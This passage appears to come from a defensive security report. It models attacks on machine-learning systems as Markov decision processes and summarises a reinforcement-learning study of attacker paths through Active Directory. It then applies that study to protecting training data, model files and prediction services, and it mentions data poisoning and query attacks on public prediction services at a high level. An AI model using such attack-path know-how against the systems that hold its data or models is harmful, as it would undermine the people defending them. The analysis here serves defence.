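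The comparison between poisoning and phishing is limited because a credential is either lost or safe, whereas the harm from poisoned data can build up over several batches. A system may also relax its checks after receiving genuine data, as in Vetrov and Podtopelny's model. The simple threshold then no longer applies, and the analyst must include the level of trust and the victim's condition in the state.

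Results about access control carry over best to machine-learning systems, because permission to read a model file or write to a training set is an ordinary computer privilege. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (Goel, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) studies a defender who can revoke a limited number of accesses in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers. The attacker sees which accesses remain and tries to reach the highest administrator account. Each attempt to use an access can succeed, fail or lead to detection, and the attacker never retries an access that failed. The state records whether each path segment has succeeded, failed or not yet been tried, so 20 segments allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

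Since exact solutions are impractical to compute for large networks, Goel and colleagues train an attacker by reinforcement learning against many defences at once. The defender repeatedly discards defences that the attacker finds easy and creates variations of the others. On a simulated network with 1,000 computers, the attacker succeeded 41.01% of the time against the best defence, and the average success rate was 1.76% lower than under an earlier method's defence. The approach also worked on a network with 4,000 computers, which was too large for the earlier method. But a trained attacker may miss the best attack, so 41% could understate the risk. Better training alone had already raised the attacker's measured success by 0.63%, more than a third of the 1.76% reduction from the better defence.

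For a machine-learning system, the defender could apply the same method to the accounts and servers that lead to the training data, the model file and the prediction service. Components that several attacks share, such as the store of training data, are natural candidates for sensors or stricter permissions. The Markov decision process must also include attacks that need no internal access. In Bitton and colleagues' demonstration, one of the two paths was to query the public prediction service, and no sensor or revoked permission inside the network would have affected it. If the probabilities are uncertain, the analyst should check whether the same defence still performs best across their plausible ranges.
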